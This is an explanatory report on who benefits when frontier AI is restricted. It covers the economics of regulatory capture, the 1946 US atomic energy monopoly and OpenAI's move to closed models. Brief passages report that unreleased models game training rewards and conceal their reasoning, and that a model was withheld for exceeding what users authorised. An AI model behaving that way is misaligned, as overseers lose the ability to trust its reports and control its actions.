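# Who gains when advanced AI development is restricted to controlled or closed programmes

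## What can be restricted, and why three groups might want it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, and most keep their best models closed, which means the developer keeps the trained parameters and sets the terms on which outsiders use the model. AI safety advocates, the companies themselves and governments have each at times wanted tighter limits, under which only a few controlled programmes could build the strongest systems or only approved people could use them. Their reasons differ, and a limit that one group seeks for safety can bring another group money or power.

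In June 2026, OpenAI initially gave only a small group of partners access to its new model, GPT-5.6. The Trump administration had asked for the limit, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

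If the model could help criminals break into computer systems, everyone who relies on those systems gained from the delay. The chosen partners gained a tool that their competitors lacked. Federal officials gained a say in whom a private company could sell to. OpenAI gave up early sales and got a release that the government had looked over. These gains are compatible, and nobody can tell from them alone which ones motivated the people who made the arrangement.

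### Four forms of restriction

Restrictions on advanced AI differ first of all in what they limit.

| Form | What it limits | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Gated release | Use: only people whom the developer or a government approves may work with the model | Anyone may train a rival model |
| Licensing | Building or release: a developer needs official permission | Every developer that meets the terms may compete |
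| Centralised project | Training: only one organisation in a country or alliance may train the most advanced models | Other countries may train their own |
| International monopoly or prohibition | Training everywhere: one joint body may do it, or nobody | Models below the agreed limit |

Companies can adopt gated release without any law. In November 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find and exploit software flaws, only to vetted security customers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Anthropic had done something similar in April with Project Glasswing, the restricted release of its model Claude Mythos. At the extreme, a developer can limit a model to its own staff and still benefit from it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed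 in August 2026 that its employees made heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it. The company called this a standard part of its research.

Restricting access to a model also does little about dangers that arise inside the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, their two main worries were that models learn to game the rewards used in training and that they increasingly conceal their reasoning. Both problems can arise before a public release. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and some insiders wanted training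 itself to stop.

Licensing requires developers to get permission from an official body, and its effect depends largely on what they need permission to do. If a developer needs a licence only to release a model, it may still train a dangerous one and use it in-house. Requiring a licence to train can prevent that model from being built, but the regulator then has to judge a system that nobody has been able to test.

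Licensing and a centralised project both give the state a veto, so people sometimes confuse them, but licensing can leave several developers to check one another. If three firms hold licences, each can lose customers to the other two, and each employs experts who could recognise and publicise another's failings. Merging the three into one national project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) removes both checks. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the same distinction. A government can be deeply involved through defence contracts or public-private partnerships without centralising anything, and one option Forethought lists is several projects that each need a central body's approval before training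 significantly more capable AI. But if licence terms are so expensive that only one firm can meet them, the country has a centralised project in practice.

National rules do not restrict foreign developers. An international monopoly or prohibition is meant to close that gap, usually for superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Someone would have to check across borders who is using large amounts of compute (the chips and computing time that training requires), so even a ban that applies to everyone would create a body with considerable powers.

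### What each group stands to gain and to lose

For safety advocates, having fewer developers means fewer places where a disastrous mistake can happen and fewer for inspectors to watch. Developers may also feel less pressure to skimp on safety work for fear of falling behind. Limiting the number of users should reduce misuse. Anthropic gave this reason for withholding Mythos, arguing in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model's ability to find software flaws would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using it safely, and that defenders needed to start first.

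Safety advocates can also oppose restriction on safety grounds. Forethought's researchers guessed that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they stressed how unsure they were.

Companies have more possible motives. Critics most often cite rent, the income above competitive-market levels that a firm earns because something keeps its rivals out. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, points out that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023 and that the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. Firms in such a market have strong reason to want protection from competition. R Street adds that some companies may support a moderate rule defensively, because they expect a harsher one if they stay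 out of the discussion.

A developer can act on three further motives without legislation. The first is protection from copying. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs, which cheaply reproduces much of the original's ability. Vetting customers makes this harder. The second is scarce compute. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos*, a leaked draft described Mythos as "very expensive for us to serve" and spoke of making it more efficient before any general release. Anthropic might therefore have begun with a short list of customers even if the model had been harmless. The third is reputation. *Release tension* (2026) describes exclusivity as a powerful marketing tool and gives the example of an Asian lender whose board called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could also get access to Mythos. Anthropic's conduct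 would look much the same under several different motives, though none of this proves that its security reasons were a pretext.

Withholding a model also hurts its developer commercially. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them trying to convince investors of their growth and governments of their safety. In September, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic for business customers at the time. Firms denied access to a model have a plainer reason to object. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that access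 to the best models has become a source of advantage in the cybersecurity business, and the AI companies help decide who gets it.

Governments mostly cite security as their reason for restricting AI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the US government gave this reason in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. Military advantage is a related motive, since a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and a state may want that ability for itself but not for its adversaries. Controlling access also gives a government leverage over a company that needs approval for its customers, and over allies whose banks and ministries want access.

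Governments might also gain revenue from restrictions. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about taking shares in them or part of their profits. A government with such a stake would collect some of the rent that its restrictions created, which would give it a conflict of interest as a regulator.

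In the same article, the policy analyst Adam Thierer explains why a government might hold back. Officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, a task he thinks markets do better, and the country could lose its lead as a result. Ministries that want economic growth or exports therefore have reason to resist security agencies' proposals.

The three groups overlap. Many of the people who told Axios they were afraid of unreleased models work at the companies that built them, and some suspected their own executives of putting profit before safety. People within the same company may therefore want different things.

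### Stigler and the demand for regulation

Much of the vocabulary that critics now apply to AI comes from two short economics papers on how private groups benefit from public rules. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, treated regulation as something that an industry acquires. The state has a power to coerce that no citizen shares, and Stigler listed four uses of it that an industry might seek: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold down substitutes or promote complementary goods, and price-fixing.

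An established industry usually gains more from control over entry than from a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been as attractive to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. Licensing also restricts entry effectively, because practising without a licence is a crime. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

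Stigler explains why a democracy would allow this even though consumers outnumber refiners. A quota takes a little money from each household and gives a great deal to each firm. Voters choose representatives only occasionally, on many issues at once, and for most of them learning about oil quotas isn't worth the effort. The industry does learn about them, and it can repay a political party with votes and money.

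Stigler thought industries get only part of what they ask for from regulation. Regulatory procedures cause delay, and outsiders gain a say in the industry's affairs. Small firms also have more influence in politics than in the market. The smallest refineries, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. An AI company that asks for a licensing agency could therefore face delays in getting permits and have critics on the agency's advisory board. Stigler also expected licensing to meet more resistance where customers were few and well organised. Large businesses buy a good share of frontier AI, and they could fight a rule that raised the prices they pay more easily than households could.

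Later writers call this outcome regulatory capture, a phrase Stigler's paper does not contain. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as industry co-opting a regulatory regime so that private welfare comes before public welfare.

The paper's evidence was thinner than its influence suggests. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Railways lost most business to trucks on short hauls, so Stigler predicted strict limits in states where the average rail haul was short, and looser ones where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half the variation between states, each in the expected direction. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay another explanation. Long rail hauls are typical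 of thinly populated states, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set much the same limits.

Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds.

Stigler's claim that regulation serves the regulated industry "as a rule" has not held up. The United States deregulated its airlines and trucking within a decade or so of his paper. Cass Sunstein, who headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, called the claim a fairy tale in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. One of his counterexamples is the 2014 requirement for rear-view cameras in new cars, which carmakers fought hard and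 officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. The claim still holds for some rules, most likely those that control entry to an industry.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler had little to say about people who want a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, included them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He had reviewed proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s and expected businesses to welcome his help against expensive ones, but some were afraid he would succeed.

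Yandle modelled his explanation on laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds and lobby for them openly. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they remove legal competition for one day a week. The two groups never need to meet, and a politician who votes for such a law can cite the Baptists' reasons while also pleasing the bootleggers.

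Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that the groups disagree over details. A ban on drinking on Sundays might please the Baptists, but the bootleggers would oppose it, because they want less competition without less drinking. The 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act show how much such details can matter. The law required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, costly devices that clean the exhaust, whether or not the station burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, since power stations now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west. A simple limit on emissions would have let each station choose the cheapest way to meet it.

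The corresponding details in AI policy would be exemptions for models already on the market, or fixed compliance costs that a large company can absorb but a start-up cannot. Rules that hamper open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, would also deserve scrutiny, because these models are the closest substitute for what closed developers sell.

Critics took up Yandle's phrase soon after Altman asked the US Senate for regulation in May 2023. An early example is Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. R Street compares safety advocates to the Baptists and large developers to the bootleggers, while granting that many of the advocates are sincere. The comparison is a little awkward because the head of an AI company may sincerely fear the technology and also profit from a rule against competitors, whereas no one in the Sunday story is both a Baptist and a bootlegger. R Street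 accepts this but argues that the effect on smaller firms is the same either way.

That reply is right about the effect on competition, but it leaves open whether the danger is real and whether the rule reduces it. Yandle's own example of the northern spotted owl shows this, though perhaps he didn't intend it to. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging to protect the owl. Timber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser, which had plenty of forest of its own, earned $86.6 million in a single quarter, 81 per cent more than a year before. Whether the rule helped the owls has to be judged by counting them, not from Weyerhaeuser's profit, which reflects the supply of timber.

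The same restriction can produce both private gain and public benefit. If a licence shuts out a careless developer, the careful ones earn more and the public is safer. Carrigan and Coglianese note that Stigler assumed the two interests conflict but never established it. Sunstein makes a similar point about companies that lobby for rules requiring competitors to do what the companies already do. Such a rule might still raise welfare, and only a look at its costs and benefits can settle that. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, remarked that challengers, as well as the largest companies, were asking for government intervention.

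The gain is still a reason to check the argument. Sunstein calls it "epistemic capture" when nobody pressures regulators but their beliefs are false or incomplete. AI regulators are unusually exposed to this because the companies know far more about their models than any official does. When the party that supplies the evidence of danger also profits from the remedy, the evidence needs a second source. The Baptists' arguments need checking too, because their sincerity doesn't prove that a rule works.

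### Four questions for each case

Motives are hard to observe, so it helps to look at things that leave a record, such as who asked for a restriction and who opposed it. Support should be checked on the details as well as the principle, because a company may call for regulation in general and lobby against the bill that would bind it. Opponents are often the people who expect the restriction to hurt them, and they have motives of their own. For example, a developer that warns of monopoly may mainly want to avoid an audit.

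One concern is that control will be concentrated after a restriction, with few people deciding what the most capable AI does and who may use it. Those who gain control may never have asked for it, or may have asked for something else. A safety advocate who campaigns for fewer developers does not get to choose which ones remain or whom they will answer to.

These restrictions differ in how easily they can be undone. A company can choose to lift its own gate, as Anthropic did when it put a public version of Mythos on sale less than three months after declaring the model too dangerous for general use (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). A statute is harder to remove because both the bootleggers and the Baptists then have an interest in keeping it. Yandle thought that such bargains mostly end when technology, prices or public knowledge change, as happened to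 AT&T's telephone monopoly once microwave and satellite links had overtaken its wires. A centralised project might be the hardest to reverse. Its designers could build in checks and balances, but Forethought points out that these would depend on policy rather than competitors, and asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had enormous power.

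## The American monopoly on atomic energy, 1946 to 1954

The United States once placed a whole technology in a centralised project and partly reversed the decision within a decade. From 1946 the federal government owned all the bomb material in the country and nearly every plant that could make it. In 1954 Congress opened reactors to private companies under licence. People who call for an AI Manhattan Project, or for a single international body to build the most advanced AI, often cite this period. During those years American officials pursued both a plan to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international authority and a plan to keep it in American hands, but only the second took effect.

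Some of the people closest to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, expected America's lead to be short. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted to share the science and keep only manufacturing and military details secret, because they thought too much secrecy could set off an arms race with the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount this history with AI in mind in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

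### An international owner for dangerous work

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. The committee passed the question to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency, chaired the group, and its physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. The other three were executives of General Electric, the chemical company Monsanto and a telephone company. The group produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

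The consultants first tried to design an inspection system and gave up. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve much the same steps, so inspectors would have to understand a plant as well as its operators did. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors. Few good scientists would want the job, and an agency that only policed would soon know too little to recognise a new kind of factory.

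The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the world's uranium, run every plant that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to establish what the ore was for. Countries and companies could still do work that the consultants considered safe, such as medical research and running some power reactors. The Authority would also spread its plants across countries, so that no state would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

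This could work in theory because nobody could make a bomb without uranium, which occurs in rich deposits in only a few places. Barnard and colleagues conceded that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. A weaker technical assumption was that the "safe" power reactors could run on denatured fuel, meaning fuel treated so that it could not readily be used in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this isn't possible.

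Under the report's plan, the United States would give up its lead in stages, sharing the bomb's design last. The report set no date for the country to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just for negotiations might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but added penalties for violations. Any of the five great powers could veto sanctions in the Security Council under the UN Charter. Baruch insisted in his speech of 14 June 1946 that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" (reproduced by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The United States would stop making bombs only when the control system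 was working and the penalties were in place.

Two of Baruch's less famous changes matter more to the question of who gains. He moved uranium mining and refining from the Authority back towards private industry, and Zaidi and Dafoe list business autonomy among his likely reasons. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the United States had given up much, and the United States could then have walked away, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden American veto.

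Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. His draft treaty would have outlawed atomic weapons at once and given countries three months to destroy any they had, at a time when only the United States had them, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report preserved by the National Library of New Zealand. He thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, and he wanted sanctions to go through the Security Council with the veto intact. His fullest attack is in the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), where he argued that the American plan was an attempt to secure a monopoly for one country and that the United States was using continued bomb production to put political pressure on others.

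Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The United States refused partly for military reasons. Its army was demobilising fast while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, explains that Washington would not give up its deterrent without adequate controls.

The Commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the vote a triumph for the Americans. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The same article shows that the gap between the two sides had narrowed a little, since Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take routine decisions by majority. The two sides still failed to agree, and Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*,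 a study for Congress, dates the negotiators' admission of stalemate to May 1948 and the suspension of talks to November 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the Baruch Plan would have failed for several reasons other than Baruch's stand on the veto. They think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was the threat of war. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko, forty years later, as certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". By the middle of 1946 the American administration had also lost hope of an agreement, and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda, which illustrates how a government can praise a restriction in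 public while offering it on terms that its rival is sure to refuse.

### What Congress made secret and public property

The fight over domestic control started before the one at the UN. In October 1945 the military backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers run the new atomic agency. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, testified on it, as did Bush and Conant. Many of the project's younger scientists campaigned against it because they wanted civilians in charge and freedom to discuss their work. Most also wanted international control. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge.

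The scientists won on civilian control but had much less success on secrecy. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in early 1946, while the bill was before the Senate, and Congress wanted to protect what most Americans believed was a secret only they had. The House passed its version by 265 votes to 79, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and Truman signed the final compromise on 1 August.

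The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians. The armed forces got a liaison committee. If it disagreed with the commissioners, the Secretary of War or of the Navy could take the dispute to the President, whose decision was final. The Commission could make bombs only with the President's consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year.

The Commission owned all fissionable material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Anyone who already held such material lost ownership of it and was compensated. Private companies could still mine uranium but needed a licence to transfer the ore.

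The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined "restricted data" as all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. The definition applied no matter who had discovered the data. Even if a university physicist had never worked for the government, her idea could be secret from the moment she had it, so lawyers later called such information "born secret". Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death.

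Congress abolished patents for inventions useful only in producing fissionable material or in atomic weapons, because patents would have required inventors to publish. It revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation, and gave inventors sixty days to report new discoveries to the Commission.

The law also barred exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Congress never made that declaration, because the talks at the UN failed. Britain lost the most, since it had paused its own bomb project, sent its experts to join the American one and expected to share the results after the war.

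Companies could not own the main plants or patent the core inventions, but the Commission could pay them to run its plants and, where defence required it, could skip the usual advertising for bids. Mining companies could receive guaranteed prices. General Electric took over the Hanford plutonium works in September 1946. The plan from Lilienthal's board would have transferred Hanford to the UN, so it would be unfair to conclude that General Electric's man on the board had been working towards the company's takeover.

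Congress also worried about private monopoly. The Act required the Commission to refuse a licence, or attach conditions, if a company's activities might keep new competitors out. This clause had little to apply to at first, because the Act also barred licences for any commercial activity that produced fissionable material. An ordinary uranium reactor produces plutonium as it runs, so a private power industry was close to impossible.

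### Why the monopoly loosened

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years after the Act and earlier than most American intelligence officers expected. Britain, which had restarted its own project, followed in October 1952.

It is hard to say how long the secrecy delayed other countries. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had given Moscow detailed bomb designs before the Act existed, and Barnard and colleagues had warned that competent scientists everywhere already knew the principal findings. The Act may have protected later improvements. Its effects on those who obeyed it are much clearer. Britain had to pay for work that it had already partly done, and American firms could not build power reactors. The monopoly also did not prevent the arms race that Bush and Conant had feared. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the number of atomic weapons rose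 from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Congress began to relax the rules in October 1951 with *Public Law 235*, which allowed some restricted data to go to other nations if the President approved. The Atomic Energy Act of 30 August 1954 (US Congress, *Public Law 703*) went further, replacing the centralised project with a licensing system, at least for electricity. It set up construction permits and operating licences for private reactors, with hearings and a right to go to court. The government still owned the fuel and kept full control of weapons.

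President Eisenhower had asked for the change in February 1954. He argued that when Congress passed the first Act, the country had a weapons monopoly to protect and atomic power looked remote, but that neither was still true. Foreign competition added pressure, with a small Soviet reactor supplying electricity to a grid from that June. This fits Yandle's account of how such arrangements end. The 1946 Act was also easier to revise because its opening section stated that nobody could yet foresee the effects of atomic energy and that the law would need changing.

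Control over the bombs loosened much less. The armed forces took custody of nearly the whole stockpile from Eisenhower's presidency onwards, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, but they could not use a weapon without the President's authority. The scientists had campaigned to keep atomic energy out of the generals' hands, and the decision to use the bomb ended up with one civilian.

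### How far the comparison reaches AI

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from these years. One is that proposals that sound extreme can become official policy after a large enough shock. Another is that people back international control for very different reasons, and it may need supporters who care mainly about national power. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, took up the cooperative approach only after finding that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

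They also warn against reading too much into the outcome, because this is a single case and one large shock could have changed it. That caution applies to some recent uses of the case. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial measures, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. ControlAI, which campaigns for AI treaties, concludes in *Cold War to Code War* that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. Both conclusions may be right, but a negotiation with Stalin at the start of the Cold War is weak evidence for either.

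Several features that made nuclear control plausible are missing or weaker in AI. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so restricting it disturbed almost nobody. AI already has customers throughout the economy, so a comparable restriction would cost far more and meet far more opposition. A spy who stole a bomb design still needed an industrial complex to build the bomb, but a thief who copies a trained model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Training a new frontier model takes a great deal of compute, which makes advanced chips the closest equivalent to uranium. But data centres have many lawful uses, so an inspector would learn much less from finding one than from finding an unauthorised mine.

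The incentives to cheat may also be stronger for AI than for atomic weapons. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, further bombs add little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. The danger of AI is harder to demonstrate too, whereas people in 1946 had seen what the atomic bomb did to Hiroshima.

In judging who gains, the most important difference between atomic energy and AI is who holds the technology when the restriction begins. The American government had paid for the bomb and owned the plants, and no company had an atomic product to defend. Private firms, however, built today's frontier AI models. A government that wanted a monopoly would have to buy these firms, seize them or form a partnership with them, and the firms would take part in negotiating the terms.

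## OpenAI's move from open publication to closed models

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its work, but by March 2023 it would not disclose even the size of its newest model. It chose secrecy without any law requiring it, whereas the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 forced secrecy on scientists who mostly wanted to publish. This makes OpenAI a useful case for asking whether a developer restricts its technology because it is dangerous or because it is valuable.

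### Public promises and private reservations

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It listed no exceptions, although the founders had already discussed some. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages released mostly through a later lawsuit, includes a June 2015 email in which Altman suggested to his co-founder Elon Musk that they keep discussing which work to open-source. In November Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI had no product to protect yet, so these reservations are good evidence that some of the worry about openness was sincere.

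In the best-known message, dated 2 January 2016, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, responded to a blog post on the dangers of open-source AI. A correspondent, anonymous in the published records, had sent the post to Musk. Sutskever accepted part of its argument. He agreed that if AI could improve very suddenly, and if safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup" to the message.

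Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to defend itself against Musk, the body of its post ended the quotation just before those words. They show that openness also served OpenAI's own interests. Altman had heard that Google's DeepMind was preparing large counter-offers to the new laboratory's staff, and Musk had told him that the whole point of the founding announcement was to attract talent. OpenAI could offer scientists the freedom to publish even though it could not outbid Google.

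Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, worked out the trade-off more fully in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short run. Closer to the arrival of advanced AI, however, sharing code and science could shrink the leading developer's head start. A developer with a year's lead can pause for six months to fix a safety problem and stay ahead, but one with a lead of only a few weeks cannot. Secrecy, on the other hand, risks leaving one group in control of the technology. Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods and developers' goals was probably good in any case.

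OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 charter that it published most of its research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing safety research to become more important.

The charter does not mention competition as a reason for secrecy, but people around OpenAI were discussing it. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had left for Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI could not match Google's spending. He added that open research might even help Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and run it at a larger scale. In March Musk's associate Shivon Zilis reported that four or five large companies seemed willing to invest in OpenAI "just for access reasons". Altman sent Musk the draft charter eight days later.

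### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI first held back a major model, GPT-2, in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and its full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI released only a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the training data. In its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI cited possible misuse for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It hoped to gain time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). OpenAI released a larger version in May and took nine months to release all four sizes, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

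A commercial motive explains little of OpenAI's initial decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, and it released the full model for free after finding minimal evidence of misuse. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the original worry "misplaced" in retrospect, but said it had taught OpenAI to release stronger systems in steps so that society could adapt.

During those nine months, in March 2019, OpenAI also set up a for-profit arm because it could not raise the billions it needed for compute as a non-profit. The arm's first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

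In 2020 OpenAI published a detailed paper on its next model, GPT-3, but kept the weights (the trained parameters) private and charged outsiders to use the model over the internet. OpenAI said the revenue would pay for research and that it could cut off customers who misused the model, which it couldn't do if they had downloaded the weights.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave test scores but left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4. Sutskever told The Verge that week that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. He said competition was the more salient reason at the time, though he expected that to change.

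### Danger or competition?

Sutskever's remark is unusually direct evidence, but it is one person's account. We can check it separately against what OpenAI has kept secret, because a company worried about danger should withhold somewhat different things from one worried about competition.

| | If danger is the reason | If competition is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts the company withholds | Weights and methods that would help others build a dangerous model | Anything that would save a rival time or money, however harmless |
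| When it withholds them | As models become more dangerous, with more sharing if the feared harm does not appear | As its lead and revenue grow, with more sharing once rivals offer something as good |
| From whom | People who might misuse the model, while auditors and officials see more | Rivals, while customers and investors see more |

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 fits the safety explanation on every row of the table, while its handling of GPT-4 mostly fits the competitive explanation. A description of GPT-4's training data would do little for someone planning a cyberattack, but it would help a rival and perhaps lawyers for copyright holders. OpenAI also restricted information about how it made GPT-4 more than it restricted access to the model, which paying customers could use from the day of its release. However, it published a long account of the dangers its testers had found, which supports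 the safety explanation and is what its charter would suggest.

Bostrom's worry about races weakens this check, because it also gives a company a safety reason to keep secrets from its rivals. A company that feared a race might have withheld the same facts about GPT-4 as one that wanted to protect its profits. But only the company that feared a race would want to help a careful rival. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Keeping that promise would cost a great deal of money, and it would be much better evidence of motive than any technical report.

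### What the Musk litigation settled

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and asked the court to make it open all its research and technology to the public (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*). When the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, his lawyer argued that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves while failing to open-source their technology. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt answered that there was no record of a promise to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Another OpenAI lawyer asked why Musk had not made his own AI company an open-source non-profit if he believed AGI belonged in one (KTVU's *Live updates*).

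The emails help OpenAI on the narrow question of what Musk knew. He had agreed in 2016 that openness would be temporary, and he replied "Sounds fine" to the draft charter. The emails also show how much the founders worried about who would control the laboratory, which neither open publication nor secrecy would have settled. In September 2017 Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that the company structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same message they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

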